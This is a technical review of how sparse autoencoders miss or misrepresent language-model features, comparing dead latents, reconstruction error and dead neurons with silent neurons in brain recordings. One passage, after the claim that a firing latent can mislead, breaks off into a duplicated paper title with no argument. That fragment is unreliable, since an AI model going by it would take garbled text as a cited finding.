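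The space in this test is unusually crowded, with 20 features present in 100 dimensions, compared with 34 in 768 in *SynthSAEBench*. TopK's result on equally common features shows that the task was possible, but Korznikov and colleagues found no similar advantage for TopK on a real model. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that such percentages depend on the artificial data and on the rule for matching latents to features. The percentages do not estimate how many features an SAE recovers from a language model.

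### Board positions

Models of board games are a step closer to real language models, because nobody designs their activations. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on two small transformers that predict the next move, one for chess and one for Othello (*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*). The training text lists only the moves, so the transformers have to work out the position themselves. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time.

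Karvonen and colleagues used two measures, coverage and board reconstruction. For coverage, they found the latent that best detects each possible fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged these latents' F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find latents that were right about some fact at least 95 per cent of the time, then used these latents together to predict the positions in another 1,000 games.

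| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs clearly found something the models had learned, since SAEs scored far lower on models with random weights. But the best single latent for a fact was often a poor detector of it, even though the latents together represented most of the position. For example, one latent might fire for a knight on f3 only in a certain opening, and others might cover the remaining cases. The probes show that the models represented nearly all of these facts.

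The coverage of 0.52 that the table gives for Othello may be too low. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which uses the same test suite, points out that the suite divides by 192 properties although only 128 can count, which caps coverage at 0.667. If the cap applied to the table's figure, the corrected score would be 0.78. But the probes scored 0.99, well above the cap, on what the table presents as the same measure, so it is unclear whether the cap applied.

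A high score can also be misleading. According to Shi and colleagues, the chess SAEs reached a reconstruction score of 0.52 even at the model's first layer, where probes find little information about the board. Many pieces stand on their starting squares for much of the game, so a latent can predict them correctly without tracking the position. When Karvonen and colleagues left those squares out, the score fell to 0.01.

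### Random models and random directions

Language models have no equivalent of the board, so researchers usually judge SAEs trained on them by indirect measures such as interpretability. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested interpretability scores by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. As in the earlier studies, a language model explained each sampled latent and then predicted where it fires.

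In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially for the larger models. They fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random vector. If a random network gets the same vector for every "cat", its activations can still be used to identify the word. An SAE can then learn a latent that responds to "cat", and "the word cat" is a correct explanation of that latent even though the network has learned nothing about cats.

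In trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, whereas in random models they still fired on only one or a few. The average interpretability score does not reflect this difference, which probably also explains why random weights did so badly on chess, since no single token in a transcript contains the board position.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and restricted what the SAE could learn. They fixed either the decoder or the encoder at random values, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They measured how well one or five latents could identify a concept, such as the language of a text. They also tested causal editing by changing latents' values, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French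 as the language spoken there.

| BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 160 | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

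Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. In their own significance tests, the fully trained SAEs were better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 for causal editing. Still, the gaps are small given how much less the baselines could learn.

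The baseline that did best is also less random than it sounds. If r is a latent's starting direction and f is a feature's direction perpendicular to it, the latent can move to

d = 0.8 · r + 0.6 · f

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02. A latent "near" its random start can therefore point a long way towards something it has learned. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers the maximum similarity from 0.6 to 0.31. The scores then fell only slightly further, to 0.64 for probing with one latent and 0.68 for causal editing, so this objection explains only part of the result.

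The average interpretability score was 0.88 for the SAE with the restricted decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained one. This score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was trained without restriction. When the encoder was fixed at random, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7. Interpretability scores therefore reflect training, but they provide almost no evidence that the decoder directions are right.

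Some tests are better at distinguishing trained directions from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which GPT-2 must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Changing a few latents gave much less control over the model's answer when the decoder was random. Other tests are too noisy to rank similar SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes running the same evaluations five times on one SAE. Some probing scores varied by 0.2 per cent, but one measure of how well latents separate concepts varied by 16 to 39 per cent at some settings. At another setting, SAEs scored worse on that measure as training continued.

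### Latents that stay silent when their concept is present

People usually interpret a latent from the text on which it fires, so they don't see the text on which it should have fired but didn't. One cause of these false negatives is feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in a 2024 paper. It occurs when one feature is a special case of another.

Suppose that a model has a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", with perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length one. On "short", the activation is w₁ + w₂. An SAE can represent this with two latents, each with a value of 1. Alternatively, the latent for "short" can supply both directions by itself, and the latent for S stays off. The reconstruction is perfect either way. If 8 per cent of tokens are other words with S and 2 per cent are "short", the average sum of the latents' values, which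 the usual penalty keeps low, is

separate: 0.08 · 1 + 0.02 · 2 = 0.12

absorbed: 0.08 · 1 + 0.02 · 1.41 ≈ 0.108

The value is 1.41 because the combined direction must also have length one. The penalty therefore favours a latent that appears to detect S but does not fire on "short".

Chanin and colleagues, as summarized by Shi and colleagues, found a case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words that start with S worked fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but did not fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 units, while every other latent changed it by less than 0.5. This evidence is strong but covers only one latent in one SAE. In a comparison of more than 200 SAEs, absorption became worse with larger dictionaries in every design but one. A larger dictionary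 may therefore find more concepts but have less complete latents for general ones.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured false negatives regardless of their cause. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires and had it write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. They sampled 10,000 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents and kept 2,061 after filtering.

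Most of these latents did well, but of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the newly generated passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human raters checked 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a latent with a high interpretability score. They judged 79 per cent of them indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83 per cent of real examples they had not seen, so the generated passages were a fair test. Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs.

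These figures probably understate the problem. The filter removed rare latents because they had too few examples. Also, the new passages resemble text on which the latent already fires, so a latent that never fires on a whole subtype of its concept can still score well. If the examples for the S latent never include "short", the language model is unlikely to write a passage with that word.

An SAE latent can learn the right direction for a feature and still stay silent whenever that feature is present. Shi and colleagues report an experiment on artificial data in which 22 latents closely matched true features. Of these, 2 had this fault in a well-trained SAE, and up to 17 had it in a deliberately degraded one. Latent C in the worked example at the start has it too.

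False negatives also distort estimates of how common a concept is:

concept frequency = density · precision / recall

If a latent has a density of 1 in 100,000 tokens and detects a concept with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, the concept occurs about 1.8 times in 100,000 tokens. The latent's density is therefore only a little more than half the concept's frequency.

### Probes on raw activations

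Latents that match a model's concepts well should be useful for detecting those concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 under four conditions in which good latents should help: few labelled examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. According to Shi and colleagues, probes that used latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression under all four conditions, though they did better on some data sets. Adding latents to a collection of standard methods didn't consistently improve results either.

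Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who also proposed the penalty on frequent firing, reported similar results in 2025. Their probes on the raw activations detected information that the latents missed, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Probes are trained with labels, while an SAE has to find its latents without them, so these comparisons are a harsh test of SAEs as a learning method. They are still a fair test of whether the latents contain the information in the activations, and in these experiments the latents often lacked some of it. A successful probe, however, shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

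### How five common claims are biased

#### "The model has N features"

A count of live latents usually underestimates the number of features in a large language model, because many features have no latent. But the count can also be too high, since one feature may have several latents. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data consist of two clusters, and a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Pairs of dense latents that point in opposite directions inflate the count in a similar way. The number of live latents is therefore best reported as a property of the SAE.

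#### "It does not represent X"

Looking for a single latent that matches a concept is biased towards finding the concept absent. The chess model represented nearly every fact about the board, but a researcher who looked for one good latent per fact would have missed many of them. Before concluding that a concept is absent, researchers should at least check that a probe on the raw activations also fails to find it. Even that may not be enough, because the result can depend on the choice of probe. Researchers first extracted the Othello board with a nonlinear probe, and others later found that a linear probe works if it predicts whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

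The opposite claim, that the model does represent X because a latent fires on it, can also be wrong. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning* *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*

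## How far latents and error resemble silent and unrecorded neurons

A researcher who finds no latent for a concept has to decide what its absence means, as does a physiologist who finds no neuron for a stimulus. Dead latents are not the silent neurons of a language model, because the two differ in a basic way, but some other comparisons between the fields are more accurate.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare how neuroscientists and interpretability researchers draw conclusions about mechanisms. They argue that every such conclusion depends partly on how the measurements are made. The paper focuses on what active units represent and do, rather than on how to interpret silent ones.

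Both fields also use the phrase "dark matter", but for different things. Neuroscientists mean cells that rarely or never fire, Olah means features too rare to find, and Engels and colleagues mean the reconstruction error. Olah explains in a footnote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that the phrase originally referred to matter that astronomers couldn't observe directly, only through its influence. The reconstruction error fits this definition best, since researchers can measure how much worse a model predicts without it.

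No published comparison seems to match each kind of latent with a particular gap in brain recordings, so the following table is based on reasoning from the two literatures.

| In an SAE or language model | Closest match in brain recording | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead latent | Unused recording channel | Neither produces data | Training can give a latent a new direction |
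| Rarely firing latent | Slow neuron dropped for want of spikes | Too few events to study | The latent may be a by-product of training |
| Feature with no latent | Unrecorded neuron | Part of the system but not of the data | The activations still contain the feature |
| Reconstruction error | Unsorted background signal | Known in total but not assigned to units | The error covers everything the SAE missed at that layer |
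| Latent that stays off because a more specific one fires | Neuron whose spikes the software assigns to a neighbour | Activity credited to the wrong unit | The SAE lowers its training loss this way |
| Dense latent | Fast-firing neuron | Few units, much of the activity | Electrodes favour the neuron, while researchers may filter out the latent |
| Model neuron that never fires | Silent neuron | Part of the system, with inputs and a history | The model's neuron can't change after training |

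### Dead latents belong to the instrument

A silent neuron still receives signals from other neurons when no one is recording from it, and its connections still reflect its past. The smaller spines that Heredi and colleagues found on silent cells are a property of the brain. A dead latent exists only as part of the SAE, so deleting the SAE removes it without changing the model's activations or output. The latent's history is that of the SAE's training.

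Researchers can also change the number of dead latents without changing the model, for example by adding an auxiliary loss when they train the autoencoder. A better electrode might detect more of the quiet neurons in a piece of tissue, but it wouldn't change how many neurons are silent.

A dead latent is therefore more like a channel on a silicon probe that picks up no neuron. An empty channel may reveal something about the tissue around it, just as a high share of dead latents may reveal that a model's activations have a large constant offset. But researchers wouldn't estimate the number of silent cells by counting empty channels. A channel can also be empty because its wire is broken, even though a neuron beside it is firing. Latent C in the worked example is similar, because its encoder is unresponsive.

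When researchers replace a model's MLP layers with a transcoder, the latents do part of the computation, so a dead latent is a silent unit of the running system. However, that system is the replacement model rather than the original.

The difference between a silent neuron and a dead latent is clearest when researchers fit a dictionary to brain recordings. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study when sparse dictionary learning can recover the variables behind a network's responses. They test their theory on language models and on the macaque inferotemporal cortex, which helps the animal recognize objects. A silent neuron would be missing from such recordings before anyone fitted the dictionary, while a dead latent would be an unused unit of the dictionary, so either could occur without the other.

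### What an intervention can show

Lee, Lin and Lee slightly raised the voltage of silent hippocampal cells and found that the cells could fire and received information about location.

The latent plays no part in the obvious way to imitate this, which is to add a dead latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. Adding a given vector has the same effect whether it comes from a dead latent, a live one or a random number generator. In the worked example, adding twice latent C's decoder direction changes the activation from (3, 2) to about (4.4, 3.4). This moves C even further from firing, as its pre-activation falls from −12 to −13.4. If the model's output changes, the experiment shows only that later layers are sensitive to that direction.

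Raising the latent's bias imitates injected current more closely. Latent C's pre-activation is −x₂ − 10, where x₂ is the second coordinate. Adding 13 to the bias gives 3 − x₂, so C fires whenever x₂ is below 3. This adds no information, however, because a constant shift changes where the pre-activation crosses zero but not how it varies with the text. In the hippocampal cells, by contrast, the added voltage revealed tuning to place that recordings alone had not shown.

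A dead latent can be examined through its pre-activations alone. The highest one in a large sample shows how close the latent came to firing, and on which text. If a latent's highest pre-activations are just below its threshold and all come from passages about chess, it may represent something rare. This is unlikely if they are far below the threshold and come from unrelated passages. For a TopK SAE, closeness to firing is measured from the pre-activation of the weakest latent selected on the same token.

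Interventions on real neurons have limits too. Hu and colleagues describe a region of the zebra finch brain involved in song. Briefly silencing it disrupts singing immediately, but the birds recover after permanent damage, so the immediate effect probably includes disturbance to other circuits. In language models, later components can partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head, a part that moves information between tokens. Injecting current can therefore show that a silent neuron can fire, but not what its firing would contribute.

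### Features without latents and unrecorded neurons

A feature that has no latent is a much better match for an unrecorded neuron, because both are active parts of the system that never enter the data. But an electrode misses many neurons because they are too far away, regardless of how often they fire, while an SAE mostly misses features that are rare in its training text. An SAE's omissions therefore probably depend more on frequency than an electrode's do.

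SAE researchers also have a better chance than physiologists of recovering what they missed. Kissane and colleagues found a latent for refusal by training a new SAE on chat text, because the model's activations already contained the direction. Physiologists can't recover the spikes of a neuron that was out of range after a session ends.

However, a recording can miss a neuron and still capture what that neuron represents. Hu and colleagues report that researchers could still decode the details of a task from the population in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for those details. Zhou and Klindt prove that an idealized trained network can have fewer neurons than there are underlying variables and still preserve all of the variables, provided that only a few are active at once and that no two such combinations produce the same response. If these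 conditions also hold for the neurons near an electrode, the recording could contain information about variables for which it has no dedicated cell.

*Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) examines how missing cells affect estimates for the human medial temporal lobe, where most neurons respond to very few stimuli. It cites an estimate that up to 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a tetrode, a bundle of four fine wires, in the hippocampal area CA1. The experimenters identified only one to five units per electrode. If there are K times as many cells as the electrode detects, and the undetected cells are silent, then the less responsive group responds to an average share of stimuli that is K times lower than the recordings suggest. The estimate for the more responsive group hardly changes.

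*Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* (2015) assumes that the hippocampus has ten silent cells for every recorded one. It models the share of stimuli each neuron responds to with a beta distribution, whose parameters a and b give a mean of a/(a + b). The fit adjusted for silent cells has a = 0.007 and b = 55, so the average neuron would respond to about one stimulus in 8,000. The factor of ten is uncertain because many of the missing cells may be damaged or poorly sorted rather than silent.

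The same correction would apply to features. The live latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE have a mean density below 26 per million tokens. If the model had a hundred times as many features, as Olah suggests, and the missing ones were rare enough to add little activity, the mean density of its features would be nearly a hundred times lower. Estimates for common features would barely change, so an SAE can be a good guide to those features even if it is a poor guide to the typical one.

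### The error and the background signal

The reconstruction error resembles the voltage that remains after spike sorting. In both cases, researchers know the total but can't assign it to individual units. Both are also mixtures. The remaining voltage contains electrical noise, spikes from unsorted neurons, and spikes that the software failed to assign to neurons it had already found.

A physiologist could subtract every sorted spike from the voltage trace and calculate the remainder as exactly as an SAE researcher calculates x − x̂. But the voltage trace captures only some of the signals from nearby tissue, mixed together, whereas x in the residual stream contains everything the layer passes on for that token. Adding the error back to x̂ therefore restores the model's behaviour completely. Physiologists have no comparable way to put the unsorted activity back into a brain and check that nothing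 is missing.

### Both ends of the firing range

Rarely firing latents resemble slow neurons that spike sorting drops for want of spikes, and in both cases a longer recording helps. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that counting the latents silent in a single batch is unreliable for language models, because it often marks rare features as dead. The paper therefore uses windows of 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens. It also calculates a recovery rate:

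recovery rate = (latents silent in one window but active in the next) / (latents silent in the first window)

If 1,000 latents are silent in one window and 200 of them fire in the next, the rate is 20 per cent. During training, a latent may recover because its weights have changed or because the right text has appeared. A finished SAE has fixed weights, so the same calculation would measure only the effect of the text sampled, as when a physiologist returns to a quiet cell the next day. A physiologist who finds a slow neuron knows it is a real part of the brain, but a rarely firing latent may be an artefact like those in the ultralow density cluster, in which case more text won't make it meaningful.

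Electrode recordings are biased towards the most active neurons, whereas SAE researchers have reasons to filter out the most active latents, which often look meaningless, and have designed a penalty to prevent them. An electrode that misses the slowest-firing neurons still records nearly all the spikes, but filtering out the dense latents in Sun and colleagues' SAE would remove at least ten active latents from an average token. If an average token had 100 active latents (an L0 of 100), that would be at least a tenth of all firings. The number of separate signals lost would be smaller, because many dense latents come in pairs that represent opposite halves of one quantity.

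Some studies, including the one by Tian and colleagues, also exclude rare latents because they have too few examples to test. A study that excludes both rare and dense latents describes only the middle of the density range, and its results may not hold for the rest of the dictionary.

### Advantages of artificial networks

Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists several advantages that interpretability research has over neuroscience. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network while it processes millions of inputs, without noise or fatigue. They can later record the same neurons again, unchanged, and switch off any neuron or set it to a chosen value. They also know the strength of every connection, which a map of a brain's wiring would not include. Researchers at different institutions can study the same network, while a physiologist soon loses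 access to the cells in a particular animal.

An artificial network therefore has no unrecorded neurons unless the researcher chooses not to record them. But Olah was writing about the network's own neurons, and some of these advantages do not extend to latents. Two groups that train separate SAEs on the same model may get different latents, because features can differ between training runs. Researchers can also record every activation and still not know how to divide the activations into features. The view becomes incomplete when the SAE describes this complete recording with a limited number of latents.

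Researchers can avoid this step by studying the neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, testing how it matches verbs to their subjects. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's performance almost perfectly. Neurons had looked much less efficient than latents in earlier work, partly because that work used the outputs of the MLP layers rather than the activations inside them. Circuits built from the outputs were about 100 times larger.

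Circuits of neurons have no reconstruction error, because the neurons are part of the model itself. The result weakens the case for latents on this task, but a neuron with mixed responses is still hard to interpret, even with a complete recording of its activity.

### Neurons that never fire in language models

The model's own neurons that never fire are the true counterparts of silent neurons. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU in its MLP layers, so a neuron's output is exactly zero whenever the neuron is inactive. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens, including encyclopedia articles, legal texts, medical abstracts, mathematics and code.

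In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of neurons never fired. Dead neurons were common only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mainly detect simple patterns such as individual words. These patterns are limited in number, so a large model may have neurons to spare. The model with 350 million parameters had no dead neurons. It also rescales its activations at a different point from the others, so the number of dead neurons may depend on design details as well as on what the model needs to represent.

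Voita and colleagues could not tell whether the silent neurons were dead or responded to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. By the 3/N rule, a neuron that is silent on 20 million tokens could still fire as often as about 1.5 times in 10 million tokens. OPT's training text had 180 billion tokens, so such a neuron could have fired up to about 27,000 times during training. They also found neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text. A researcher who discarded the beginning of every passage would count these as dead.

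Training can kill a model's neurons much as it kills latents. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a ReLU model with 1.5 billion parameters and a mild penalty on neuron activity. More than 30 per cent of its neurons became permanently inactive, most of them early in training. The researchers then repeated the training, but after each step they replaced the input weights of any dead neuron with 90 per cent of their old value plus 10 per cent random noise. This prevented almost all the deaths, but average accuracy on seven tasks rose only from 46.2 to 46.6 per cent. The model trained without the penalty scored 46.4 per cent. At this level of sparsity, the extra neurons seem to have been of little use.

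Many newer models use smooth activation functions that are rarely exactly zero, so researchers need another definition of a dead neuron. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained with Muon, a popular optimizer. Under Muon, a neuron with small gradients can also receive small weight updates, so it barely changes and its gradients stay small. The paper counted a neuron as dead if its gradients would give it less than 1 per cent of the average update and its typical activation was below 5 per cent of the layer's median.

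| Source | Model | Test for a dead neuron | Dead neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | OPT, 66 billion parameters | Silent on over 20 million tokens | Over 70% in some early layers |
| Cetin and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters, with sparsity penalty | Silent for a training step of about 1 million tokens | Over 30% on average |
| Dewulf and colleagues | Rnj-1, 8.3 billion parameters | Very small gradients and activations | About 1% overall, mostly in early layers |
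| Dewulf and colleagues | Laguna-XS.2, 33.4 billion parameters | Very small gradients and activations | About 28% of the first layer |

Dewulf and colleagues tested Rnj-1 on four data sets of web text, code and mathematics. More than 99 per cent of the neurons that were dead on one were dead on all four. This makes it unlikely that most of them specialize in a kind of text that a single data set lacks. The test could still miss very rare features, because it uses typical activations. A neuron with a value of 10 on one token in a million and zero on the rest has a root-mean-square activation of only 0.01. The researchers call this part of their study preliminary because they could examine only the finished models, not their training.

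Dead neurons in a language model resemble the permanently silent cells that Ovsepian proposed more than they resemble the silent cells of the hippocampus. Hippocampal cells can start to fire after a small change in voltage, and the brain can strengthen their connections at any time. A trained language model's weights are fixed, so a neuron that no input can activate will stay silent unless someone trains the model further.

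Forcing one of these neurons to fire is a proper equivalent of injecting current, since the neuron is part of the model and its output goes to later layers. But the effect may mean little if the neuron died early in training, because its output weights are trained only when it is active and so will have received almost no training.

### Remedies that carry over

Physiologists reduced their bias towards active cells by locating neurons when the electrode touched them. SAE researchers can do something similar by drawing latents at random from the whole dictionary, including dead and dense ones, and reporting how many they later exclude. But a random sample of latents can't reveal features that have no latent. Researchers must find those by starting from a list of concepts, as Templeton and colleagues did with the London boroughs, and checking how many have a latent.

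A fixed stimulus set, like the standard sounds that Hromádka and colleagues used, would also help. With a shared set of at least 10 million tokens, taken from short passages in many documents, researchers could compare activation densities across SAEs for the same model. They can replay the set exactly, which physiologists cannot do with a living brain.

Reports should also include the units that did not respond. *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* separates cells that fired but did not respond to any stimulus from cells that never fired and so escaped detection. An SAE study could similarly report three numbers:

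- latents that were silent throughout a large general sample
- latents that fired in that sample but not on the text used in the experiment
- concepts on the researchers' list for which they found no adequate latent

Counting the latents and the missing concepts together would be misleading, because the latents reflect the SAE or the choice of text, while the missing concepts may be features of the model.

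SAEs also have a useful equivalent of paired recordings, in which a pipette records a neuron's true spike times. Labelled text shows where a concept occurs, and a probe can check whether the model's activations contain it there. If they do and the latent for that concept stays off, the SAE has missed the concept.
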